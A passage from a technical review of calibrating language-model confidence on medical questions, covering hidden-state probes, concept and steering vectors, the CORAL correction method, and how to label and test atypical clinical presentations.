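| MedQA, clinical shorthand | 0.631 | 0.14 |
| MedQA, new specialties | 0.753 | 0.03 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The specialty drop is measured from 0.784, the AUROC on new questions from the training specialties. The drops for style assume the researcher can choose the best layer for each style. If the researcher chooses the layer using only textbook questions, the average drop over the other three styles rises from 0.095 to 0.160. Training on all four styles recovers about 0.06 at a fixed layer.

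Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions as MedQA-style patient descriptions, with the answer options unchanged, did not help (0.559 against 0.561). Mishra and colleagues infer that the cause is probably how MedMCQA's examiners write wrong options.

Another likely cause of the 0.21 drop is that Claude rewrote the answers. It tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, so a classifier that only counts words had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten questions, but only 0.52 on the original MedMCQA questions. When Mishra and colleagues trained and tested the probe on MedQA's original options, where length doesn't help either, its AUROC was 0.653 instead of 0.775. When Claude rewrote MedMCQA's answers as well as its questions, the MedQA probe reached 0.727. Much of the drop may therefore come from losing clues that the rewriting introduced. Mishra and colleagues argue that their comparisons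 don't depend on answer length because the same procedure produced all the inputs, but the main MedMCQA test used the original wording.

The drop matters for atypical cases, whatever its cause. A probe's weights reflect the differences between right and wrong answers in its training set. If that set consists mostly of textbook patients, a heart attack without chest pain also differs from the training data, and the probe may no longer separate right from wrong answers. The scale of the scores can shift too. For Llama-3-8B, the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' own words and 0.04 for slang. A cut-off chosen on typical patients could therefore miss most errors on atypical ones, or reject nearly every answer.

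In one of its worst errors, the probe gave a score of 1.000 to a wrong answer about a 62-year-old with worsening finger joint pain from osteoarthritis. The answer blamed an immune attack on the cartilage, which would fit rheumatoid arthritis. The error resembles mistaking an atypical stroke for a mental illness.

The small drop across specialties is more encouraging, since it suggests that unfamiliar medical content alone does little harm. The probe also did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones in all 16 combinations of model and style. But only 38 of the 500 questions named a rare disease, most of these comparisons included training questions, and a rare disease can present typically. Mishra and colleagues did not label atypical presentations, so the size of the drop for them is unknown.

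### What the probe may be reading

A probe can predict errors without any information about what is wrong with a particular answer. Suppose a model answers 100 dermatology questions with 95% accuracy and 100 preventive medicine questions with 70% accuracy. A probe that recognises only the topic would give every dermatology answer the same high score and every preventive medicine answer the same low score. Its AUROC would be 0.72, close to the values in the medical study. It could help decide which topics need more checking, but it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a topic.

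A predictor may learn to recognise cues in the question, such as its subject or the fact that it offers two choices. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) calls these cues question-side shortcuts and proposes a measure, AQE, that estimates how much of a predictor's performance comes from them.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question directly controls for topic and difficulty. Kirin did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model on synthetic logic puzzles, using a probe that read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Across different questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, token probability combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe. Within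 pairs of answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. There were only 73 pairs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 84% if the pairs are independent. This is evidence that the probe detects more than question difficulty, but Kirin could not confirm the result on school mathematics problems or on a second version of the model.

The medical study has a similar safeguard, because every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The question alone therefore can't reveal the label, but features of the answer can, as the word counts show. Mishra and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and the average AUROC fell to 0.488. This rules out a testing procedure that gives high scores even when the labels are random. It doesn't rule out length as a cue, because shuffling also breaks the link between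 length and correctness.

A probe may also be reading the model's own judgement of the answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested this with four open models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and film questions. Lu sampled several answers to each question, kept one right and one wrong, and asked the model to judge whether each was correct. A probe that reads correctness should score right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses, while a probe that reads the model's judgement should do the opposite.

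A simplified version of Lu's mathematics shows why an ordinary probe can go either way. Suppose the hidden state contains $+u$ for a right answer and $-u$ for a wrong one, plus $+v$ if the model endorses the answer and $-v$ if it rejects it. Most answers are either right and endorsed or wrong and rejected, and the difference between those two groups is $2u + 2v$. With this difference as the probe's weights, a wrong endorsed answer outscores a right rejected one by

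$$\langle (-u+v) - (u-v),\; 2u+2v \rangle = 4\left(\|v\|^2 - \|u\|^2\right)$$

The probe therefore ranks the wrong answer higher whenever the trace of the model's opinion is stronger than the trace of correctness.

Lu generally found that probes follow the model's opinion of an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Even probes fitted only to right and wrong labels did so in all eight tests where they were moved from mathematics to films or the reverse. Such a probe would catch errors that the model would rate as wrong if asked, but miss those it would rate as correct, which probably include confident misdiagnoses of atypical patients. Lu deliberately selected cases where opinion and correctness conflict, so the results don't show how common such cases are, and none of the questions were medical. Tracking the model's opinion could explain why the probe and self-evaluation performed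 similarly in the medical study, although two signals with the same AUROC can catch different errors.

### Whether models know more than they say

Researchers often describe a successful probe as evidence that a model knows more than it says. In one example from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a small model solved a mathematics problem incorrectly and stated a confidence of 5 out of 5, while a probe gave the solution an error score of 0.932. The paper concludes that the model knows it is wrong but does not say so.

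The evidence supports the narrower claim that hidden states contain information about errors that the stated confidence lacks. A probe learns to extract this information from many answers already marked right or wrong, but the model may not use it when stating its confidence. In Kirin's experiment, a separate language model trained on the visible text of the reasoning predicted errors about as well as the probe, so much of the information was also available in the visible text. Transfer is also poor. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a probe trained on mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on everyday science questions, whereas a probe that detected a general awareness of being wrong should transfer better.

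The largest medical study of this gap, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), examined the strength of evidence behind clinical claims. It collected 45,134 claims, of which 20,611 had one of four evidence grades from "high" to "very low". For 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, a probe predicted the grade from the hidden state at the end of each claim, with a median AUROC of 0.718. The probe was right 47% of the time. When asked to state the grade, the models were right about 22% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing among four options.

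That comparison overstates the gap. Nearly half of the test claims (48.5%) had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would have beaten the probe's median accuracy. The probe was trained on 14,425 graded claims and could learn how common each grade was, while the models were given at most eight examples. In addition, about 96% of the graded claims came from a database of clinical trials, where the grade was the trial's rank for risk of bias within the collection. A model can't infer where the cut-offs between ranks lie. However, the models' stated grades also failed a fairer test, rank correlation with the true grades, which doesn't depend on how common each grade is. Their correlation was about zero (−0.03 without examples), compared with 0.34 for the probe.

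The controls also weaken the idea that the models have hidden knowledge of evidence strength. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim had an AUROC of 0.789, better than the probe's, and adding the hidden states did not improve it for any of the 22 models. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.52 when it was trained on two grading systems and tested on a third. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the signal mostly reflects vocabulary, and that a simple text classifier could flag weakly supported claims about as well. Evidence strength also doesn't measure correctness, since a well-supported treatment can later turn out not to work. On a subset built to separate the two, the direction for evidence grade predicted whether a claim was true no better than chance.

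*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) measures "internal confidence" by the average probability of the answer's tokens, not from hidden states. Ferdous tested two small models on 100 food photographs, both clean and with six kinds of damage such as blur, glare and darkness. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its stated confidence usually separated right from wrong answers little better than chance, while token probability had an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions.

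Many of those high values are based on very few errors. On clean images the model was 99% accurate, so the AUROC of 0.92 is based on one wrong answer and 99 right ones. Strong glare provides a better test because the model made 13 errors, and token probability still outperformed stated confidence (0.91 against 0.69). In the darkest images, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but stated confidence fell by only 3 points and token probability by 6. With 78 errors to detect, token probability had an AUROC of 0.62, no better than the 0.68 for stated confidence. Token probability also failed on dark images for SmolVLM, the other model, with an AUROC of 0.54. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before a photograph reaches the model, because neither kind of confidence gives adequate warning that the image is too dark.

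## Using concept vectors to change stated confidence

A concept vector is the direction in which a model's hidden states change when a chosen concept, such as "this case is atypical", is present. People choose the concept in advance, whereas a probe trained on right and wrong answers may pick up any feature that separates them, and researchers often can't tell which. Researchers can use the vector to score each case and correct the stated confidence afterwards. They can also change what the model writes by adding the vector to the hidden states while the model runs, which is called steering. Steering can shift stated confidence by tens of percentage points. In one set of experiments it also improved calibration, but a separate estimate of accuracy determined how far to shift the confidence. In a large test on MedQA, steering did not make a model's answers more accurate.

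### Building the vector from matched cases

To build a vector for atypical presentation, researchers could write two versions of the same case, such as a 70-year-old woman with diabetes who is having a heart attack. In the typical version, she has crushing chest pain that spreads to her left arm. In the atypical version, she is breathless and nauseated but has no pain. Her history, the test results, the question and the answer options stay the same. The researchers run both versions through the model and save the hidden state at the last token of each. Since the texts are otherwise nearly identical, the difference between the two hidden states should mostly reflect the presentation.

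A single pair would also capture traces of the particular words that changed, so the researchers repeat this for many diseases and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_i^{\text{atypical}} - h_i^{\text{typical}}\bigr)$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state for case $i$ and $n$ is the number of pairs. The result is a difference-of-means vector. The table shows an invented example in which each hidden state has only two numbers.

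| Case | Typical version | Atypical version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | (1.0, 3.0) | (2.0, 3.2) | (1.0, 0.2) |
| Stroke | (4.0, 0.5) | (5.2, 0.1) | (1.2, −0.4) |
| Pneumonia | (2.5, 2.0) | (3.3, 2.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |

The average difference is (1.0, 0), so in this example atypicality raises the first number and leaves the second alone.

The other common method trains a linear classifier to distinguish the atypical versions from the typical ones and uses its weights as the vector. Been Kim and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 and called the result a concept activation vector. The two methods can produce different vectors. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and atypicality raises only the first, but both rise equally with the length of the text. The classifier can cancel out length by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives it the vector (1,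 −1). This vector detects atypicality well, but adding it to a hidden state also changes the second number, which atypicality doesn't affect.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) found such a difference in Llama-3.1-8B. The two kinds of vector pointed in quite different directions, but they sorted the model's medical errors into three types about equally well (51.2% and 51.5% correct).

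Even with matched cases, the vector can still score new cases badly. In the table, the first number is 4.0 for the typical stroke and 2.0 for the atypical heart attack, so a score based on this vector would rate the stroke as more atypical. This happens because the difference between diseases is larger than the difference between the two versions of a case. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, which makes such differences easier to separate, but the problem can remain. In Liu's data, the variation among hidden states of the same type was two to four times as large as the gap between the averages of the types.

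Like the other measures of atypicality, a concept vector may miss the stroke with only psychiatric symptoms. If the model processes the case as an ordinary psychiatric illness, its hidden state may not encode atypicality at all.

### Correcting confidence with the vector's score

To score a case, researchers combine its hidden state with the vector in the same way as with a probe's weights. They then subtract the average score $m$ of a set of calibration cases and divide by the standard deviation $d$:

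$$s = \frac{\langle v, h\rangle - m}{d}$$

A case with $s = 0$ is about as atypical as the average one, and a case with $s = 1.5$ is one and a half standard deviations more atypical. A calibrator can combine this score with the model's stated confidence $p$. The following rule uses invented coefficients:

$$\text{logit}(p') = \text{logit}(p) - 0.8\,s - 0.5, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

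The −0.5 lowers the confidence of every answer to correct for general overconfidence. The −0.8 lowers confidence further for atypical cases and raises it for typical ones. A stated confidence of 0.90 has a logit of 2.20.

| Score $s$ | New logit | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (more typical than average) | 2.20 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 2.50 | 0.92 |
| 0 (average) | 2.20 − 0.50 = 1.70 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 (atypical) | 2.20 − 1.20 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.62 |

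The correction doesn't change the answer, because it comes after the model has finished. Three answers that all had a stated confidence of 0.90 now have different values, so the correction can also improve the AUROC if the atypical cases contain more errors. In practice, researchers would fit the coefficients on cases with known answers. The rule has the same form as the logistic regression that could test a chatbot's own typicality ratings, with $s$ in place of the rating.

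*Calibrating Large Language Models with Concept Activation Vectors for Medical QA* (Qin, 2024) proposes using concept activation vectors to calibrate medical answers. In a two-sentence description on their website, Qin says that the framework improves calibration and safety but gives no data. Qin's CV also lists a project on concept-based calibration in healthcare, without results. It is therefore unknown whether a vector would track errors better than GPT-3.5's written typicality ratings, which did not track them.

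### Adding the vector while the model runs

Steering changes the hidden state itself:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the change to the hidden state. With the vector (1.0, 0) and $\alpha = 1.5$, a hidden state of (2.0, 1.0) becomes (3.5, 1.0), as if the case were more atypical. A negative $\alpha$ would make the case look more typical. The change affects every later layer and every later token that draws on the changed state.

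Adding the vector can therefore change the model's answer as well as its confidence. For example, suppose the logit for "heart attack" is 1.0 higher than the logit for "panic attack", and each unit of steering strength $\alpha$ reduces this lead by 0.8. At $\alpha = 1$, heart attack leads by 0.2 and the model chooses it. At $\alpha = 1.5$, panic attack leads by 0.2 and the model chooses that instead. A calibrator can't cause such a switch. Researchers can prevent it by adding the vector only when the model states its confidence, either after its answer is fixed or in a separate run.

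### How far stated confidence moves

The main experiments on steering confidence used vectors for confidence itself and tested them on mathematics and general knowledge. None used a vector for atypical presentations.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters how confident they were that they could solve a problem, without having them solve it. Eleven versions of the prompt pushed the models towards higher or lower confidence. For each problem, Miao and Ungar took the average hidden state when the stated confidence was above 75% and subtracted the average when it was below 25%, then averaged these differences over all the problems to get one vector. They scaled it so that the vector added at $\alpha = 1$ is as long as the average hidden state, which makes even $\alpha = 0.75$ a large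 change. The table gives the average stated confidence on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | $\alpha = -0.75$ | No steering | $\alpha = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |

Comparing answers to the same question removes most of the influence of topic and difficulty, as the matched cases do. But the high and low confidences came from differently worded prompts, so the vector may partly represent an instruction to sound sure or unsure, although Miao and Ungar write that this comparison also controls for the wording of the prompt.

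A vector built only from mathematics problems also raised confidence on MMLU, the general knowledge test. With $\alpha = 0.75$, Llama's average confidence rose from 18.7% to 76.2%, but Qwen's rose only from 64.0% to 68.8%. The size of these shifts is uncertain. Llama's confidence without steering was 48.5% in another MMLU experiment, so something other than the vector must have differed between the two experiments.

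Steering also changes stated confidence in larger models. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested three 32-billion-parameter models that reason in writing before they answer. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, the researchers added a sentence asking for its confidence from 0 to 9. Their vector was the average of 100 high-confidence hidden states minus the average of 100 low-confidence ones. Subtracting it lowered stated confidence by 3.3 to 5.2 points, depending on the model. Adding it raised confidence by only about one point, probably because many ratings were already near the top of the scale.

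The effect depends strongly on where in the text researchers add the vector. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B after it answered trivia questions. Adding the vector at the line break after the answer changed the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the colon where the model was about to state its confidence had the largest effect in layers 30 to 35. Adding it at the token just after the line break had no effect.

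This pattern suggests that the model evaluates its answer right after writing it and retrieves that evaluation when prompted for its confidence. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues copied the hidden state at the line break from a question answered with low confidence into one answered with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying a state from another high-confidence question caused no comparable fall. The evaluation also does more than restate token probabilities, since six measures based on them explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence.

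These experiments show that researchers can locate a model's confidence and change it. They weren't designed to make confidence match accuracy.

### What else a confidence vector changes

A vector that separates high from low stated confidence may not separate right from wrong answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models later saw their answers again and decided whether to show each one to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC over 46 combinations of model, test set and prompt. For token probability, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

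Even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, it would predict whether a model withholds an answer better than whether the answer is right. For example, if a model withholds every answer with confidence below 60%, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly, but even well-calibrated confidence can't predict perfectly which answers are right. Kumaran therefore took the four models that did not reason in writing and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. The conclusion depends on token probability capturing most of the information these models have about correctness. Commitment is also related to correctness, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

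In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained two probes on the hidden state right after the answer. One predicted whether the model would later give or withhold the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. The cosine similarity between their weights was −0.01, which means the two directions were nearly at right angles. Kumaran also steered the model with the part of the confidence vector that was at right angles to the corresponding vector for token probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. If the same holds for medical answers, adding a confidence vector could make a model more likely to give a diagnosis whether or not it is right.

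Cheng and colleagues found a related side effect in reasoning models, which often reach an answer and then go back to check it. Steering towards high confidence after such an answer shortened the rest of the reasoning by 1,323 tokens on average, and steering towards low confidence lengthened it by 2,511. Neither change had much effect on accuracy. But when the researchers steered weakly towards high confidence from the start, Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. This drop is uncertain because it amounts to only six attempts if the model tried each of the 30 problems four times. Averaged over five test sets, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

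Cheng and colleagues suggest that early overconfidence makes the model skip necessary checks. In a case of atypical heart attack, for example, the model could settle on indigestion before considering a heart problem.

### Why moving confidence does not calibrate it

Being able to change a model's stated confidence isn't enough to calibrate it. In the earlier invented example of 100 patients, the model always states a confidence of 0.85. Suppose steering lowers every confidence by 15 points. The overconfidence on the 10 atypical patients falls from 45 points to 30, but the underconfidence on the 90 typical ones grows from 5 points to 20, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.15. The two groups need corrections in opposite directions, and the vector doesn't determine how far to move the confidence for a given patient.

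Miao and Ungar faced the same problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions for stated confidence and actual accuracy were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so moving a hidden state along the confidence direction gives no information about whether the model will be right. To solve this, they added a probe that estimates the model's accuracy on each question from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They recalibrated the probe's estimates with isotonic regression and used them as targets.

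Miao and Ungar measured the average stated confidence at many steering strengths so they could look up the strength that produces each target confidence. For example, Llama's average confidence on MATH was 37.4% at $\alpha = -0.25$ and 45.3% without steering. If the probe estimates an accuracy of 40%, a straight line between these two points gives $\alpha \approx -0.17$. Miao and Ungar used a smoother curve and averaged 50 stated confidences for each question.

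The ECE on MATH fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on individual questions also fell, from 0.202 to 0.105 for Llama. This is stronger evidence than the ECE alone, because a model that always stated the same confidence would have a small gap on individual questions only if they were all about equally hard for it.

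However, the improvement comes from the probe. Once the probe has estimated an accuracy of 40%, a program could display "40%" next to the answer. Steering makes the model write the number itself, which adds some error because a given steering strength produces the target confidence only on average. Miao and Ungar compared steered confidence with unsteered confidence, token probability and the SteerConf prompting method, but not with the probe's recalibrated estimates, so their results don't show that steering improves calibration beyond what the probe achieves. Steering could still be useful if the number has to agree with the rest of the model's text, for instance when the model also explains its doubts to a patient.

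The model stated its confidence in a separate run, so steering could not affect its answers. Miao and Ungar chose this design because steering made a model less accurate when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same run, and larger shifts in confidence reduced accuracy more. The method needs questions with known answers, access to the model's hidden states and many extra runs. The three models tested were small, and none of the four test sets was medical.

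### Using hidden states to correct the answers

If hidden states contain signs of an error, researchers might try to correct the answer as well as lower the confidence. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) reports success with a method that changes the probabilities of the answer options. CORAL runs the model once for each option and averages the hidden states over the option's tokens. A small neural network then predicts the gap between the model's probability for the option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

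The method subtracts the average of these predicted corrections, so that they sum to zero, and adds the results to the model's probabilities:

$$p'_j = \frac{\max(p_j + \gamma\,\tilde r_j,\ 0)}{\sum_k \max(p_k + \gamma\,\tilde r_k,\ 0)}$$

Here $p_j$ is the original probability of option $j$, $\tilde r_j$ is its correction and $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction. A strength of 1 worked best. Suppose four options have probabilities of 0.20, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20, and corrections of +0.42, 0, −0.11 and −0.31. With $\gamma = 1$, the sums are 0.62, 0.35, 0.14 and −0.11. Replacing the negative value with zero and dividing by the total gives 0.56, 0.32, 0.13 and 0. The answer changes from the second option to the first, with a confidence of 0.56.

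The table compares CORAL with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples. Each cell gives the few-shot value first, then the CORAL value.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral-7B | 61.3% → 64.2% | 0.185 → 0.033 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% → 74.2% | 0.164 → 0.042 |
| | DeepSeek-7B | 50.8% → 54.0% | 0.221 → 0.062 |
| RACE | Mistral-7B | 61.4% → 74.9% | 0.032 → 0.031 |
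| | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4% → 71.0% | 0.106 → 0.035 |
| | DeepSeek-7B | 55.7% → 73.1% | 0.044 → 0.026 |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | 73.7% → 74.4% | 0.150 → 0.088 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.7% → 85.0% | 0.122 → 0.103 |
| | DeepSeek-7B | 70.5% → 72.2% | 0.157 → 0.085 |

Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, but only the gains on RACE, a reading comprehension test, were large. The improvement in ECE is harder to attribute to the hidden states, because the comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which doesn't use hidden states and might have achieved much of the same improvement. MMLU contains some medical subjects, but the main results pool them with all the others. These figures also describe the model's probabilities for the answer options, not confidence it states in words.

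Miao and colleagues also applied the network to four test sets they had not trained it on. Mistral's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose from 61.9% with few-shot prompting to 73.5%. Some of the other reported gains depend on the baseline. Their conference slides show Mistral improving from 27.4% to 45.7% on a mathematics test, but the paper reports 44.9% with few-shot prompting, so the gain over few-shot prompting is less than one percentage point.

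Liu's results on medical questions were negative. Liu used the term "overthinking" for long wrong attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at questions it got right in at least six of ten attempts. These made up 31% of the model's wrong attempts. Liu built vectors that pointed from the average hidden state of these errors to that of right answers, and added them while the model answered the 1,273 MedQA test questions.

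None of 29 settings of vector type, layers and strength reliably raised accuracy. The main version changed it by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Accuracy fell by 12.1 points when every case received a general vector pointing from wrong towards right answers. In three settings that Liu examined more closely, the vectors changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, and in two of them at least twice as many changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

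Choosing the most common of ten sampled answers corrected some of the errors and raised accuracy by 7.4 points, but it takes ten times as much computation.

A weak signal could partly explain the failure. Liu's probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, but always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%, and the probe detected only 34% of the overthinking cases. However, steering with a stronger signal, from a probe that distinguished overthinking from right answers with 81.5% accuracy, raised the model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

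Liu also calculates that 29 results near zero would be very unlikely if the true improvement were 2.5 points or more. This calculation overstates the evidence because all the settings used the same questions and related vectors, but the main version's confidence interval is enough to rule out a large benefit. The study doesn't contradict Miao and Ungar's calibration results, since Liu measured whether steering corrects answers, not whether it improves stated confidence.

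Liu also cites a 2026 study of clinical triage by Basu and colleagues, in which hazards could be identified from the model's hidden states with an AUROC of 0.98, but four methods of intervening in the model failed to make use of this information.

### Why a readable signal may not be a usable lever

A probe needs only a correlation between the hidden state and the outcome, but steering works only if later layers use the direction that researchers change. Suppose the first number in a hidden state determines the model's answer and the second merely rises and falls with the first. A probe can predict the answer from either number, but changing the second has no effect on the answer. Kumaran and colleagues observed something similar at the token just after the line break, where a probe could read the model's confidence but steering had no effect.

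The opposite problem is that a direction may have too many uses. About 88% of Liu's overthinking vector coincided with a general direction that separates right from wrong attempts, which the model may need to reason at all. Removing the overthinking direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The direction for refusing a request hardly overlapped with the others, and steering with it worked. Researchers can't yet use overlap as a general test of what they can steer, because this comparison covers only two directions.

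The signal may also appear too late for steering to prevent a mistake. When Liu's probe read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to reason, its accuracy was 54.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The probe worked better after the model had finished its answer.

A vector averaged over many questions also contains little information about the right answer to any particular one. It would have to move the model towards diagnosing a heart attack in one patient and pneumonia in another, and these differences largely cancel out in the average. The vector can represent features that right answers share, such as shorter reasoning, but not the diagnosis that the model missed.

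CORAL avoids several of these problems. It corrects each option separately, so it can favour a particular diagnosis. It also changes the probabilities directly, so the model's later layers don't have to use the signal. Its predictor combines many numbers in the hidden state. When Miao and colleagues removed 300 features one at a time from the hidden states of DeepSeek-7B, the ECE changed by an average of about 0.01 percentage points. Steering with the 128 features that had seemed most useful slightly worsened both accuracy and calibration.

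Liu's one positive result also came from a more flexible method, a small neural network that adjusted each hidden state individually. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 right answers wrong, raising accuracy by 2.8 points. The successful methods in CORAL and in Miao and Ungar also used a trained predictor to set a separate correction for each case, while most of Liu's failures involved adding the same vector to many cases.

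The calibrator based on an atypicality score would share two of CORAL's advantages. It corrects each case separately, and it doesn't need the model to use the vector. It needs only a score that helps predict errors beyond what the stated confidence already predicts. If the score were useless, the fitted rule would largely ignore it and the answers would stay the same, whereas a poorly chosen steering vector could turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

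## Testing calibration on atypical cases

A single calibration figure for a whole test doesn't show how far to trust a model's confidence in an atypical case. A model that always states 0.85 confidence can look perfectly calibrated overall and still be 45 points overconfident on atypical patients. Researchers first need to define what counts as atypical, then label the cases, fit any correction on one set of cases, and test it on another. They then need to report calibration for the atypical cases alone as well as for all cases together.

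Researchers have to define atypical cases before they see the results, because otherwise they may choose a definition that fits the model's errors. If they try 20 definitions unrelated to accuracy, they can expect about one to show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. They should also keep the prompt fixed, because changing it can change the model's confidence. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* measured how confidently models located the origin of epileptic seizures in the brain. Compared with a plain prompt, adding solved examples raised average confidence by about 14%, and a method that combines several sampled answers raised it by 35%.

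Researchers should use separate sets of cases to fit a confidence correction and to test it, because a correction fits the cases used to create it better than new ones. The fitting set must include atypical patients, or researchers can't estimate how much to lower confidence for such patients. All wordings of one case must stay in the same set so that the test uses only new cases.

### Who decides that a case is atypical

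Clinicians can compare each patient with the usual picture of the confirmed diagnosis. Harada and colleagues offer a possible labelling rule, based on their four kinds of feature. They describe four patterns with a high risk of diagnostic error, all of which lack the disease's classic features:

- suggestive features only
- suggestive and uncommon features
- uncommon features only
- features that are classic signs of another disease

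Two clinicians who know the diagnosis, but not the model's answers, would apply the rule independently, and a third would settle disagreements. Researchers can report their agreement as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two clinicians agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each clinician calls 20% of the cases atypical, they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.22 / 0.32 = 0.69. Labelling errors usually make the typical and atypical groups look more alike. If a fifth of the "atypical" group in the constant-confidence example were really typical patients, the measured overconfidence would fall from 45 points to 35.

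*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* comes closest to this procedure, since the two physicians who graded its 25 Japanese cases consulted a third when they disagreed. The published kappa of 0.84 measures agreement on whether GPT-4's diagnoses matched the correct ones, not on the grades, so the reliability of the grades is unknown. The set also has no typical cases for comparison.

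No larger set of written cases with clinicians' labels for atypicality appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. In *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) note that current evaluations of these tools don't specifically include atypical presentations, and they expect that it will be difficult to assign such cases a reliable correct answer. They also recommend dropping cases that better systems do not solve more often than weaker ones. This removes badly written cases, but it could also remove atypical ones in which a familiar pattern misleads even the best systems.

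Some newer test sets take their unusual cases from published case reports. *CUPCase* (2025) contains 3,562 reports, and *MTDiag* (2026) selects reports of rare, atypical or difficult presentations. Journal editors in effect chose these cases, for several reasons. *CUPCase* mixes rare diseases, uncommon presentations of common diseases and unexpected responses to treatment, so its average result doesn't isolate atypical presentations.

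*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tests models on 100 pictures of typical anatomy and 100 of atypical anatomy. GPT-5 was 36.0 percentage points less accurate on the atypical pictures, or 46.3 points if each anatomical variant counts equally regardless of how many pictures show it. No model answered "unsure" for more than 10% of the atypical pictures.

Prevalence data offer a more objective label. Researchers could call a patient atypical if fewer than 10% of people with the disease have the same combination of features. But about one third of the heart attack patients in the large American registry had no chest pain, so under this rule a lack of chest pain would not be enough to make a heart attack atypical, even though doctors miss these cases more often. Good data on combinations of symptoms are also scarce. DDXPlus, a synthetic collection that *MTDiag* draws on, has 1.3 million cases covering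 49 diseases, so combinations are easy to count, but the counts depend on the rules that generated the cases.

Labeling cases as atypical by their distance in hidden-state space requires no clinicians and can cover thousands of cases. But this distance measures how atypical the input is, so unusual abbreviations may count as much as an unusual illness. Also, if each model's own hidden states define its atypical group, two models' groups will contain different cases and their results won't be comparable. Using one separate model to label the cases for all of them would avoid this problem.

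Asking the tested model to label which cases are atypical is circular, because it can mislabel as typical the very cases in which it is most overconfident. Suppose doctors label 20 cases as atypical. The model rates ten of them as atypical, gets seven right and states a confidence of 0.75. It rates the other ten as typical because they resemble another disease, gets one right and states a confidence of 0.90. Its overconfidence is 5 percentage points on the ten cases it rated as atypical, but 42.5 points on all 20, where it gets eight right with an average confidence of 0.825.

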